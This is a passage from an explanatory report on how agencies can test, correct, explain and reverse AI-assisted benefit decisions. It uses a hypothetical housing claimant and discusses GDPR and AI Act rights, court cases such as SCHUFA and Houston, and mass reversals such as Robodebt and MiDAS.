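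Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, show how much a panel can change the measured result. They had 51 school students look for arthritis in 50 knee X-rays, with and without help from a deliberately imperfect AI system. The AI raised the students' accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3%, measured against the labels in a public database. But the AI had learned from labels in the same database, so a student who copied one of its errors was marked correct if the database label had the same error.

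A radiologist and two trainees then graded the images blind. The panel found 23 of the 50 unclear. On the other 27, the AI raised accuracy only from 78.4% to 80.8%, a difference that could be due to chance. A housing agency that tests its system against its own past decisions may exaggerate the system's value in the same way.

The panel was also an imperfect standard. Before its members discussed the images, their agreement on whether a knee had arthritis was only 0.381, measured by a version of kappa for three or more people. Images that received the same set of initial grades could still end up with different final results. The agency should therefore measure its panel's agreement too.

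#### Consistency among experts

Panels are expensive, and most agencies already hold thousands of old decisions, each made by one official. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way to find the decisions on which other officials would probably have agreed.

The first step is to train a model to predict what staff decide, and to select the cases in which it gives one decision a probability of at least 95%. If the model's probabilities are accurate, staff made the predicted decision in at least 95% of these cases.

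A confident prediction may still reflect one person's habit. If the same employee takes nearly every call on the night shift and always closes a certain type of report, the model will confidently predict closure. To detect this, the researchers estimate how each prediction would change if one employee's past decisions counted slightly more. If at least one employee's decisions would noticeably change the prediction, they drop the case when a few employees have most of the influence or when different employees' decisions push the prediction in opposite directions.

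The final model learns from the staff decision in the remaining cases and from the recorded outcome in all others. In Allegheny County, the recorded outcome was whether the authorities removed the child from home within two years. Hotline staff also try to find families who need help but not separation, and this outcome misses them.

De-Arteaga and colleagues tested the method on 46,544 calls from 2010 to 2014, before the county had its screening tool. Their model predicted removals about as well as a model that learned only from removals, and it was clearly better at identifying cases where the county later offered the family services or investigators confirmed the allegation. They could compare the models only on calls that staff had chosen to investigate.

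The method assumes that officials who agree are right. The researchers simulated experts who wrongly rejected women, and measured how often a model ranked a person who needed priority above one who did not. Guessing would score 0.5, and a model that ignored the experts scored 0.795. The new method scored 0.816 when half of the experts rejected every woman, because it mostly ignored their bias, but only 0.602 when all of them did. A large change in the share of women selected gave a warning of bias, but such a change alone cannot prove it.

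The method would also count the wage error as expertise if Pryce's agency had put it in the manual. The Allegheny staff had also made their decisions before any tool could influence them. An agency whose caseworkers have always had a tool has comparable data only if they decided some cases without it.

#### Keeping the spread of opinion

When five experts decide a case and three of them would keep the benefit, the usual practice is to record "keep" and discard the other two answers. Developers can instead train the model on the split itself, by giving the case a label of 0.6. During training, the model chooses a probability *p* that makes the following penalty as small as possible:

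−[0.6 × ln(*p*) + 0.4 × ln(1 − *p*)]

The penalty is lowest when *p* is 0.6, so the model learns to give uncertain predictions where experts disagree. With a majority label of 1, the penalty would be −ln(*p*), which keeps shrinking as *p* approaches 1, so the model would learn to predict values close to 1.

The choice can affect conclusions as well as predictions. In the X-ray study, Baltay and colleagues counted the unclear images first as healthy and then as diseased, and the students' remaining tendency to follow the AI's mistakes changed direction. Nobody could have seen this if the researchers had kept only one final label for each image.

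The drawback is that five opinions on each of 400 cases, at 15 minutes each, take 500 hours. A score of 0.6 also doesn't show why the experts differed. If they read the regulations differently, the agency should settle what the regulations mean rather than build the disagreement into its software, because claimants are entitled to a decision based on the law, not on the average opinion of the staff.

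#### Passing doubtful cases to people

A system can also withhold its recommendation when its confidence is low, which researchers call *deferral*. In the simplest version, developers weigh the harm of a mistake against the burden of a careful human decision. If they judge the harm to be ten times the burden, the system should defer whenever it has less than a 90% chance of being right. Pryce's recommendation had a confidence of 0.58, so under this rule her caseworker would have seen her pay data but no recommendation.

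The agency has to set aside staff time for those cases. If 1,500 of the 10,000 monthly cases fall below the threshold and each takes 15 minutes, staff will need 375 hours a month. The system's confidence must also be reliable. A model trained on data in which late wages always counted as a rise in income could wrongly recommend the cut with 95% confidence.

More advanced systems also estimate how well the official would do, and defer where the official is more likely to be right, but developers have to define "right". On the Allegheny data, De-Arteaga and colleagues found that such a system predicted removals about as well as their own method, but was significantly worse at finding families who needed services, because it measured staff performance only by removals.

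They also suggest using deferral to withhold the recommendation where experts consistently agree, letting the model specialise in the other cases. Officials would then not mistake the system's output for independent confirmation of their own view. In the researchers' tests, however, using the experts' agreement during training worked better than switching between a model of the experts and a model of outcomes as each case arrived.

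### Testing, releasing and checking the change

The agency should test a correction on cases that a panel has settled, and keep some of those cases out of training. If it tested on ordinary past decisions instead, the corrected rule would appear wrong in all 482 late-wage cases where caseworkers had accepted a cut. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025) describes a similar problem in software that recommends products or films. People can respond only to the items they see, so adding their responses to the test data reinforces the bias in the evaluation.

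Suppose the policy officials decide that the agency must count wages by when claimants earned them, and developers test the new rule on 500 settled cases:

| | Cases | Wrong under the old rule | Wrong under the new rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late wages | 60 | 48 | 6 |
| All others | 440 | 7 | 12 |
| Total | 500 | 55 | 18 |

The total falls by two-thirds, but errors among the other claimants rise from 7 to 12. Someone should read the newly wrong cases before release. If the software is counting holiday bonuses as late wages, the developers may be able to fix that in a day.

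The agency can then release the new rule in two offices while the others keep the old one. The ICO suggests preparing a fallback in case reviewers find a serious problem, and agreeing how long to use it while developers fix the system. The housing agency's fallback could be to have staff decide all claims with irregular pay manually.

The entry in the change log should let a stranger follow the whole correction:

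- **Change:** rule INC-04 now counts wages by the period in which the claimant earned them; rule set 42 replaces 41.
- **Reason:** 138 overrides in three months, with links to the cases and to the policy decision.
- **Approval:** the head of benefits policy for the meaning of the rule, and the system's owner for the software.
- **Test:** 500 settled cases, including the list of those that became worse.
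- **Release:** dates for each office, and instructions for returning to rule set 41.
- **Follow-up:** the date of the next check and the person responsible.

Code 9 overrides may fall because the correction worked, or because caseworkers stopped objecting when nobody seemed to listen. After three months, the agency should have officials re-decide, blind, a random sample of late-wage claims from the pilot offices and the others. If wrong recommendations have become much rarer only in the pilot offices, the new rule is the likely reason. The agency should also tell the caseworkers who reported the fault what it did about it, so they have a reason to report the next one.

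### Whether agencies have done this with AI

As of December 2026, there appears to be no well-documented public case from 2025 or 2026 of a government agency changing an AI system because of overrides its staff had logged. Agencies may have made such changes without publishing them. Canada's 2024 draft directive would have required departments to use their override records in this way, but it isn't evidence that any department has done so.

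Britain's DWP has taken a step towards correction by using officials' decisions to judge a model that flags requests for advance payments of Universal Credit. According to Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, the department acknowledged in its fairness analysis that the model was more likely to refer people who were not UK nationals. It also considered how often officials rejected the advance after a referral. As with all such labels, this comparison is weakened because the officials knew that the model had flagged the person. It would be stronger if officials decided a sample of cases without knowing whether the model had flagged them.

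## Answering a challenge from the record

A corrected rule helps later claimants, but Pryce's benefit has already fallen. When she rang on 8 July, she had only a letter saying that her income had risen. She has to find out how the agency reached that conclusion, show what is wrong with it and get someone to decide again. At each stage, someone at the agency has to explain part of the record in plain words.

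| Stage | Fields needed | Who explains | What Pryce needs to hear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning that AI was used | Raw output, notice | The official who takes her call | "Software recommended this cut and a caseworker accepted it." |
| Obtaining the record | Case identifier, which links the rest | The data protection team | "This is the record of the decision. We removed one item, and this is why." |
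| Finding the error | Input values, sources, versions | The official responsible for the system | "The software added your wages of 2 May to those of 30 May and treated both as pay for May." |
| Arguing the point | Legal authority, key decision point, reasons, displayed screen | A benefits policy official | "Our rule counts pay when it arrives. We cannot point to a regulation that says so." |
| Getting a fresh decision | All the evidence, old and new | The new reviewer | "You earned €730 in April and €730 in May. Your benefit should be €420." |

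### Learning that AI was used

The letter of 10 June didn't mention the system, so Pryce might waste weeks asking her employer whether it had reported the wrong pay.

The agency may have had no duty to tell her. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, requires organisations to tell people about decisions that are solely automated, and the agency will say that a caseworker made this one. Article 26 of the AI Act goes further by requiring deployers to tell people when a high-risk system listed in Annex III makes, or helps to make, decisions about them. But that duty starts in December 2027 at the earliest, along with the Act's other high-risk rules. Britain has no robust, enforceable requirement of this kind, according to Public Law Project's *Securing meaningful transparency of public sector use of AI*. The charity wants public bodies to mention the tool in the decision letter and explain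 its part in the outcome, even if the tool only supported an official.

Suppose Pryce has one month from the date of the letter to appeal, until 10 July. The GDPR gives the agency a month to answer a request for her data, and up to three if the request is complex. If she waits for the record, she will miss the deadline. The official who takes her call should therefore register it as a challenge at once and let her add her arguments later.

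### What EU data protection law opens

Under Article 15 of the GDPR, Pryce can obtain a copy of her personal data, whether a person or a system made the decision. That covers her pay figures and the recommendation, since data that an organisation generates about a person is also personal data. It may not cover rule INC-04, which is not about her.

The same article also gives people a stronger right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions covered by Article 22. Article 22 prohibits solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, unless a contract requires them, the law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. A national law that authorises them must at least let people obtain human intervention, give their views and challenge the result.

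#### SCHUFA: when a score is itself a decision

The German credit agency SCHUFA relied on much the same defence as Pryce's agency would. A lender had refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said that its clients made the actual decisions.

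The EU Court of Justice (CJEU) rejected that defence in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). It held that producing the score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was too low. The CJEU also wanted to close a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA would owe OQ no explanation, and the lender could not give one because it did not know how SCHUFA had produced the score.

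Pryce's case is harder because her agency both uses the system and makes the decision. It can explain the result itself, so a court might not extend the ruling that far. Mike (2026), in *Another View on Article 22 GDPR*, reads SCHUFA together with national rulings and takes a broader view, arguing that human review does not take a decision outside Article 22 if reviewers rubber-stamp outputs without criteria for interpreting them or authority to depart from them.

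Pryce could point to the 38 seconds and the unopened second screen. The agency could reply that its caseworkers override 5% of recommendations. That figure shows that caseworkers can reject a recommendation, but not that anyone considered rejecting the one in her case.

#### Dun & Bradstreet: what an explanation must contain

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company refused a woman known as CK a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The credit company later gave her information suggesting her credit was very good, which could not explain the refusal.

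The CJEU held that people in CK's position have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. A complex formula or a detailed account of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell a person how far different data would have changed the result.

For Pryce, such an explanation could be one sentence: "If your wages of 2 May had counted towards April, the software would have recommended €420." To check this, the agency can move that payment to April in the stored inputs and rerun them through model 3.2 and rule set 41. If the agency did not record those versions, it might describe today's system instead of the one it used in June.

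Mike notes that national courts have disagreed on whether this right covers decisions that a human genuinely made. The law may also change. The European Commission has proposed amending the GDPR, including Article 22, and the changes were still contested in May 2026, according to Legance's *What's at stake with the Digital Omnibus* (2026).

### Article 86 and the British safeguards

Article 86 of the AI Act fits Pryce's situation better because it covers decisions that a deployer takes "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk system, even if a caseworker clicked "accept". If the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. Article 86 does not entitle them to the logs or the code.

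Pryce probably cannot use Article 86 yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI postponed the start date of a chapter that does not include Article 86, so her lawyer could argue that the article has applied since August 2026. The agency would answer that the rules defining high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027, and that a system already in use has even more time.

The British safeguards cover only solely automated decisions, so they would not help a claimant whose caseworker was meaningfully involved. Where they do apply, the ICO's draft guidance of March 2026 says that an organisation must give information about the particular decision, not just repeat a general privacy notice. The organisation should explain how to challenge the decision when it announces it, and must normally act on a challenge within a month. It should also use a system whose audit trail shows the key decision points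 and the factors considered at each.

| Right | What it opens | If an official formally made the decision |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 15, access to personal data | The data about the person, including the recommendation | Still applies |
| GDPR Articles 15 and 22, automated decisions | An explanation of how the system used the data, and safeguards such as human review | Applies if the output in effect decided the case; otherwise disputed |
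| AI Act Article 86 | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Applies, but probably not before December 2027 |
| UK safeguards on automated decisions | Information about the decision, human review and a way to contest it | Do not apply if the official's involvement was meaningful |

### Arguing the point

Once Pryce has the record, she can see the two pay dates. They prove what the system did, but not that it was unlawful. The agency may argue that "income for the month" means money that arrives in that month.

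She can reply that the record cites no legal provision for rule INC-04, so the agency has to find one. She can also ask for the record of the previous month's decision. If pay counts in the month it arrives, she had no earnings in April, yet the agency left her award at €420. The agency will struggle to defend a rule that it applied only when it reduced her award.

A policy official has to explain why the rule is lawful, though a developer can explain why it was convenient to program. The caseworker's reason, "Her income has doubled", is easier to challenge, because Pryce had told the agency the previous October that her pay dates varied and the caseworker did not address this.

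### Houston: scores that nobody could check

Unlike Pryce, who can check the system's sum by hand, teachers in Houston, Texas, could not check how their scores were calculated. From 2011 to 2015 the school district rated many of them partly with EVAAS, a system owned by the software company SAS. EVAAS compared the growth in their pupils' test scores with the state average, then divided the difference by its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty. Teachers who scored below −2 went into the lowest of five bands. The district aimed to retain no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective. Nine teachers and their union sued.

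In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas examined a system for scoring teachers. SAS kept its code secret even from the district, which did not check the scores. The teachers' expert could not reproduce the scores, despite having far more access than a teacher would get. Each score also depended on other people's data. The district had told teachers that correcting one person's information would mean paying to rerun the whole analysis, which might change everyone else's results.

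The judge compared the teachers with two air traffic controllers who had lost their jobs over drug tests. The controllers could not have their urine samples retested because the samples no longer existed, and an appeal court had ruled that a description of the laboratory's methods was no substitute. The district objected that a score was only one factor a hearing officer might consider. The judge did not believe an officer could freely disregard the score, given the district's targets and a policy that made low scores a ground for not renewing contracts.

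The ruling let the teachers' claim of unfair procedure go to trial. The judge rejected their other claims, including that EVAAS was an irrational way to measure teaching, because the US Constitution lets governments use "blunt tools". The teachers could object that they had no way to check the calculation, but not that the measure was a poor one. That distinction would matter to Pryce in an American court, because her system calculated exactly as its designers intended. Checking the arithmetic would not be enough, and she would have to show that rule INC-04 misread the benefit regulations.

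Education Week (2017) reported that the district settled in October 2017. The district agreed not to dismiss teachers based on such scores as long as the teachers could not independently test or challenge them, according to AFT's *Federal Suit Settlement*, a press release from the national teachers' union. It also paid $237,000 towards the costs of the case. The settlement binds only that district, and no trial tested the judge's reasoning.

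### Chinook: notes that nobody kept

Canada's immigration department, IRCC, introduced Chinook, an Excel-based tool, in 2018 to cope with rising numbers of visa applications. Chinook displays applicants' details in columns and offers ready-made reasons for refusal, which officers can adapt. The department says that Chinook contains no AI and makes no recommendations. Its use still raises the question of what a court needs to see, because each day the department deleted the material Chinook generated, including officers' working notes.

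Fatemah Mehrara had run a production workshop in Iran until the pandemic halted it, and she applied to study management in Canada so she could run one better. An officer refused the application, doubting that she would return to Iran and seeing no logic in her plan. According to the file, Chinook had helped to process the application. Mehrara argued that the court could not review the refusal without the working notes, any risk indicators and the Chinook spreadsheet.

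The Federal Court of Canada disagreed in *Mehrara v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2024). It treated working notes as temporary reminders that the officer's final reasons replace. The department had flagged no risk indicator in Mehrara's case, and everything else in the spreadsheet was also in the main case system. The judge still set the refusal aside and sent the application to a different officer, because the first officer had not explained why Mehrara's detailed study plan was unconvincing.

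*Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making* (Karas and Asadi, 2026) describes similar results for four other applicants. Two lost because they could not connect the tool to a specific error, and two won because the reasons given for the decisions were illogical or did not engage with their evidence.

Pryce could win the same way, by comparing the caseworker's reason with her own application form. This approach fails when the written reasons look adequate. Suppose the caseworker had pasted in "I have considered the claimant's irregular pay dates" without opening the second screen. Canadian courts presume that officials considered all the evidence, and only the log could show otherwise. Karas (2026), in *AI and accountability*, notes that applicants must prove a tool's effect but often cannot get the information they need to do so.

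The judge in Mehrara's case warned that daily deletion "may not reflect best practice" and that the result could differ where risk indicators are present. IRCC's guidance, *Document retention/digitization and disposition*, tells offices to consider whether a document may be essential evidence in proceedings after a refusal. Staff can hardly make that assessment for notes that are deleted the same day, before the applicant can object.

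Moosapeta (2025) reports in *Refused applicants will now get more transparency from IRCC* that the department has sent officers' decision notes with some refusals of temporary visas and permits since 29 July 2025. The immigration lawyer Will Tao told The PIE News that the first examples contained the same boilerplate as before and did not include the use of Chinook, triage information or timestamps. In its 2026 AI strategy, the department states that it does not automate refusals. In *Drawing the Line*, Bellissimo (2026) welcomes that commitment but argues that tools like Chinook still influence how officers reason.

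### Objections to disclosure

#### Trade secrets

Vendors may lose business if competitors learn how their systems work. The Houston judge's answer was to let SAS keep its secrets but overturn the policy of dismissing people based on them.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the CJEU held that an organisation claiming secrecy must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. The same applies to other people's personal data, which an outsider might need to check a score like those in Houston. A country cannot adopt a general rule that trade secrets outweigh the right of access.

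If only the judge sees the disclosed material, errors can go unnoticed. A judge may see nothing odd in two May payments, while Pryce would know at once that one was for April. The judge may also need technical help, and the Vienna court in CK's case appointed an expert. In trade secret litigation, EU law allows a court to restrict documents to a small group that includes at least one person from each side and their lawyers, a compromise that could work here too.

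#### Gaming by applicants

Agencies worry that people who know how a system works will adapt their answers to it, and this is a serious concern for fraud checks. If an agency publishes that its system flags cash deposits above €900, people may deposit €890 instead. The agency could tell a claimant which deposits it questioned and show the threshold only to the judge.

The objection is much weaker in Pryce's case, because she cannot change wages that her employer has already reported. Regulators do not always accept the objection for general rules either. Mike describes how Sweden's data protection authority fined the bank Klarna in 2022 over the information it gave about automated credit decisions. Klarna had listed the types of data it used, but the authority also expected it to disclose the circumstances that always led to a refusal.

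#### Protecting deliberation

Officials may stop writing down doubts if they expect a claimant's lawyer to read them. Daly explains in *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence* that courts generally protect internal deliberations unless there is reason to suspect something unlawful. He concludes that people who want to know how governments use AI should try access-to-information requests and law reform rather than judicial review. But an access request cannot recover notes the department has deleted.

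An agency can protect its officials' deliberations and still disclose the system's part in a decision. It should normally disclose any recommendation, risk flag or confidence score the system produced, since these are not an official's deliberations. It can keep a caseworker's deliberative notes, such as "not sure about this one", under restricted access until the time for a challenge has passed, and let a judge read them if the claimant gives a specific reason.

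### Getting a fresh decision

The second reviewer should be someone other than the first caseworker. But a different official who starts by reading "reduce to €180" may still be anchored by that figure. The order in which the reviewer sees the record can reduce the risk:

1. The reviewer receives the pay data stored in June, the October application form, the regulations and anything Pryce has added. The recommendation, the first decision and its reasons stay hidden.
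2. The reviewer works out the award and saves the result with reasons.
3. The software then shows the recommendation, the first caseworker's reasons and the log. The reviewer explains any difference from the saved result and may change it, but the first version stays on file.
4. The reviewer writes the decision, says which evidence is new and answers each of Pryce's points.

The third step protects against mistakes by the second reviewer, who may have missed something the first caseworker noticed. It also shows what caused the error.

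The reviewer will rarely be completely blind to the first result. Pryce probably complains in her letter about the cut to €180, and the challenge itself suggests that something went wrong. Staff can cover the figure in her letter but should not remove her arguments to do so.

The reviewer should not rerun the system as a check. Rule INC-04 would produce €180 again, and the repeated figure could look like independent confirmation. For the same reason, the reviewer should read Pryce's letter rather than an AI summary of it.

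The ICO's draft guidance supports much of this. It says the reviewer should have the original facts and the claimant's new evidence, and the organisation should record how that person reviewed the decision. Random spot checks do not satisfy the British right to human intervention, because the claimant must be able to ask for the review.

If the reviewer gets €420, the letter should state that the agency counted Pryce's April wages as income for May. If the reviewer still gets €180, the letter has to cite the provision that makes those wages income for May. Pryce can then take that question to court, where the judge will have the same record.

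## Making decisions reversible, singly and in bulk

Suppose the new reviewer decides on 20 August that Pryce's benefit should have stayed at €420. The agency paid her only €180 on 1 July and again on 1 August, so it owes her €480. Correcting this involves the law, the agency's software and Pryce's own circumstances.

*Legal reversal* means replacing a decision under a power to reopen it, which officials don't always have. In common-law countries, the doctrine of *functus officio* can bar an official from revisiting a finished case unless legislation allows it. *Technical reversal* means restoring the earlier state of the data, here Pryce's award and the income figure that the agency sent to the heating-allowance scheme. *Practical reversal* means repairing the harm. Pryce may have borrowed money for her July rent, and €480 won't cover the interest. A payment also won't get her flat back if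 her landlord evicted her.

An agency can manage one of these without the others. A clerk can retype an award in a minute without having the legal power to change it, and a court can quash a debt while the agency's software keeps sending demands for payment.

### How Canada ranks decisions by reversibility

Canada's four impact levels take account of how reversible a decision's effects are. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's 2023 directive, the effects of Level I decisions are often "reversible and brief". At Level II they are likely to be reversible and short-term, at Level III they can be difficult to reverse and ongoing, and at Level IV they are often "irreversible and perpetual". Mabkhout (2026), in *Directive*, describes the same range in the text as amended in June 2025 and points out that the directive does not address how to reduce automation bias in the human who makes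 the final decision at the two highest levels.

The level depends on more than reversibility. An older version of the Government of Canada's assessment tool distinguished the levels by how reversible the effects were and how long they were expected to last. The May 2026 version lists these alongside the system's context and the risks of its data, and the total score determines the level. The 20 questions on impact, which cover reversibility among other things, are worth 52 of the 169 risk points. A system with the worst answer to all 20 and no risk points elsewhere would score 31%, which would put it at Level II, where effects are supposed to be likely reversible.

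A real system would pick up other points too, but an agency cannot tell from the level whether it could undo a particular decision. The agency should list the decision's effects and ask, for each one, who could undo it, how quickly, and what harm would remain.

### Measures that keep a way back, and their costs

#### Waiting before a cut takes effect

The agency posted Pryce's letter on 10 June and cut her benefit on 1 July, a week before she rang. If it had waited until 1 August, it might have settled the matter before she lost anything. But if the agency makes 1,200 cuts a month and they average €150, delaying each one by a month costs €180,000 a month. If a tenth of the cuts are wrong, €18,000 of that goes to people entitled to it. The agency could reduce the cost by delaying only large cuts and those based on irregular pay.

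It can also keep paying the old amount until an appeal ends. In Goldberg v. Kelly (1970), the US Supreme Court required a hearing before a state stopped welfare payments, because a recipient may have nothing else to live on. In Mathews v. Eldridge (1976), it did not require a prior hearing for disability benefits, partly because those don't depend on financial need. Pryce's housing benefit does depend on need, so her case is closer to Goldberg.

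If 100 people appeal each month and an appeal takes three months, continued payments cost €45,000 for each month's appeals. The agency may be able to reclaim the money from claimants who lose their appeals, but they may be unable to repay it. The agency should tell claimants about that risk before they choose.

#### Keeping earlier states

An ordinary backup is a poor way to reverse one decision because restoring it affects everyone. If the agency restored its whole database to 8 June, Pryce would get her €420 back, but thousands of others would lose correct changes. The payment system should instead keep old entries, as the decision record does, and store both the date each award takes effect and the date someone entered it.

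| Entry | Monthly award | Applies from | Entered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision 5 | €420 | 1 June | 8 May |
| Decision 6 | €180 | 1 July | 9 June |
| Decision 7 | €180 | 1 August | 9 July |
| Correction of decisions 6 and 7 | €420 | 1 July | 20 August |

This table shows an auditor what the agency paid in July and what it should have paid. Decision 7 continued the wrong amount, so the correction has to cover it as well. The main cost is software, since an old payment system may need expensive changes before it can accept backdated entries.

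#### Approval before actions that nobody can undo

A person should approve any action whose effects may be impossible to undo, such as telling a landlord that a tenant's benefit has stopped. The approver must see the evidence, or the approval will become another quick click on "accept". If the agency takes 100 such actions a month and each approval takes 20 minutes, staff will spend about 33 hours a month on approvals.

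The software also has to enforce the step. In 2022 Australia changed its law to require officials to consider a job seeker's circumstances before cancelling income support. In December 2024 the head of the employment department admitted that cancellations had still occurred automatically, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework*, which found the cancellations unlawful.

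#### Halting the system and working without it

Someone must have the authority to halt the system as soon as there is good reason to suspect a fault. The halt should also stop actions that follow from the system's decisions, such as debt recovery. During the correction of Robodebt, Services Australia, the benefits agency, could not pause recovery of all debts of a particular type without slow manual work. InnovationAus reports that the ombudsman thought this created a significant risk of wrongly pursuing people.

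The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention of ADM* (2026) calls for fail-safe oversight where processing puts people at high risk. For a housing agency, a safe failure would mean that existing payments continue while the system is down. Staff can't make all 10,000 monthly decisions themselves, because at 15 minutes each they would take 2,500 hours. Staff could start with new claimants and people who report losing income. If there are 800 such cases, they would take 200 hours.

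The agency should test this fallback by having one office work without the system for a day every six months, because caseworkers who always start from a recommendation may lose the skill of deciding without one. Canada's 2023 directive required continuity plans for some systems, but the 2024 draft removed that requirement. Mabkhout's summary of the requirements that vary by level in the 2025 text does not mention such plans, although departments may still need them under other policies.

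### AI agents that send notices or move money

An AI agent raises the same questions at each step of its task. Canada's directive can cover such agents, because it applies to systems that make one or more decisions in a series leading to the final one, according to the Government of Canada's guide to its scope. The housing agency could set controls like these:

| Agent's action | What may remain after a correction | Control |
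|---|---|---|
| Drafts a letter | Nothing outside the agency | Ordinary review |
| Sends a letter | The claimant has read it and may have acted on it | Hold letters for a day before sending |
| Changes an award | Nothing, if someone corrects it before payday | Dated entries and a limit on changes per day |
| Pays money | The recipient may have spent it | A unique number for each payment and a daily limit |
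| Passes a debt to a collector | Demands, fees and a damaged credit record | Human approval every time |

The limits matter because agents act quickly. An agent that sends one letter a second could send 1,400 wrong letters in 23 minutes, long before a weekly check. Agents may also repeat an action after a technical error. For example, an agent might order a payment of €480 to Pryce, receive no confirmation and order it again. If both orders carry the same payment number, the payment system can reject the second.

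Stopping an agent partway through a task can leave a claim with the award changed but the letter unsent, for example. Staff need the log of completed steps to decide whether to finish the task or undo it. They can reverse a database entry, but if a letter has already gone out, they can only send another to correct it.

### Correcting 11 weeks of decisions

Suppose the vendor releases version 3.3 of the housing model in September. When an employer corrects a pay figure, the software should replace the old figure with the new one, but version 3.3 adds the two together. Nobody notices for 11 weeks, during which caseworkers make about 25,000 decisions.

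Reopening all 25,000 decisions at 45 minutes each would take 18,750 hours, or more than a year for ten people working 35 hours a week. Because the decision records include the version and the inputs, the agency can search for decisions that used both version 3.3 and a corrected pay figure. It finds 1,400, and reopening those would take 1,050 hours, or three weeks for the same team.

The search will miss people if the agency has misunderstood the fault. Developers should rerun all 25,000 sets of stored inputs on the repaired version and list every case where the recommendation changes. Staff should also check a random sample of the 23,600 files that the search did not return. If they check 300 and find no errors from the fault, the error rate among those files is probably below 1%, but even 1% would be 236 people.

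#### Notice and fresh decisions

The agency should first halt version 3.3 and pause any cuts or debt recovery in the 1,400 cases. It can restore the previous payments provisionally while staff review the files, starting with households whose benefit has stopped. This may overpay a few people whose income did rise, so the agency should decide beforehand whether to ask for the money back.

All 1,400 households should get a letter explaining the fault, the months it affected and what will happen next. They shouldn't have to apply for a review, because the agency already knows who they are. Those whose award turns out to be right need to hear that too. According to InnovationAus, the ombudsman was concerned that Services Australia had no plans to contact people whose Robodebt debts did not qualify for a refund. Many might have known about the scandal but not whether it affected them. A public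 notice can also reach people the search missed.

A reviewer then decides each case afresh from the stored evidence and anything the claimant adds. Suppose they find that 900 households were underpaid. In 260 other cases the original caseworker had already spotted the inflated income, and in the remaining 240 the extra amount was too small to affect the award.

#### Repayment and debts held by others

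If the 900 households lost an average of €200 each, the agency owes €180,000 plus any interest. It must also make sure other schemes don't count the repayment as new income. Otherwise, a claimant could recover €200 in housing benefit and lose a heating allowance because of it.

The agency may also have demanded that some households repay earlier benefits, and passed those debts to the tax authority to deduct from refunds. Deleting a debt from its own database would not stop the deductions. The agency has to use the record of effects to find each recipient of the wrong information, withdraw the debt and get confirmation of the withdrawal. It should then repay households what the tax authority collected, plus any fees, and ask for their credit records to be corrected.

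### Three mass reversals

#### Robodebt in Australia

Robodebt ran from July 2015 to November 2019, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021). It spread a person's annual income from tax records evenly over 26 fortnights. Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then earned nothing and claimed benefits for the other half. The system would treat them as having earned A$1,000 in every fortnight, so their truthful reports of no income would look false.

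The Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement* explains that the system raised a debt based on the tax data if the person did not send other evidence in time. The New Daily (2023) reported that the government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people. Services Australia's *Notice of proposed settlement* (2025) describes recovery through debt collectors and seized tax refunds.

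Annual tax records could not show what someone had earned in a particular fortnight, so people who wanted to dispute a debt had to look for old payslips. In 2020 the government decided to refund debts that relied on income averaging rather than recalculate each one. It paid most refunds late that year, according to Services Australia's *Robodebt class action settlement*. In 2022 it paid a further A$112 million under the settlement, calculated much like interest.

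Claimants agreed to that settlement without important evidence about what officials had known. In 2014, before the scheme began, government lawyers had raised doubts about whether averaging was legal, but much of this evidence emerged only through a later royal commission. In June 2026 the Federal Court of Australia set the original settlement aside because of the new evidence and approved another (*Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia*, 2026).

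Under the new settlement, reached in 2025, the government pays a further A$475 million in compensation. SBS puts the number of registered claimants at about 125,000, which would give them an average of A$3,800 each. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, they can choose a fixed payment, expected between October 2026 and March 2027, or an individual assessment. Payments based on these assessments should start in mid-2028, 13 years after the scheme began. Caulfield (2026) reports in *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout* that the company that funded the case has appealed over its own share.

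Compensation can reduce a person's benefits. The Department of Social Services promised in *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax* to exempt the payments from income tests, recovery schemes and tax. In September 2026, Parliament passed a bill covering some of these exemptions, according to OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026). Recipients must still report changes in their bank balances, and these changes could affect their benefits. SBS links the scheme to hunger and suicides, which compensation cannot undo.

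#### MiDAS in Michigan

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced a system called MiDAS in October 2013. It compared claims with employers' records and sent questionnaires about apparent discrepancies, often to online accounts that claimants no longer used. If claimants did not reply within ten days, the system could find them guilty of fraud without anyone checking. The agency then demanded the benefits back with a penalty of up to four times the amount, and seized wages and tax refunds.

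The agency later reviewed 62,784 fraud findings. It reversed 85% of the 40,195 that the system had made alone and 44% of the 22,589 in which staff had some part. Staff involvement was associated with a lower error rate, but thousands of those findings were still wrong. By August 2017 the agency had finished the review and was refunding about $21 million.

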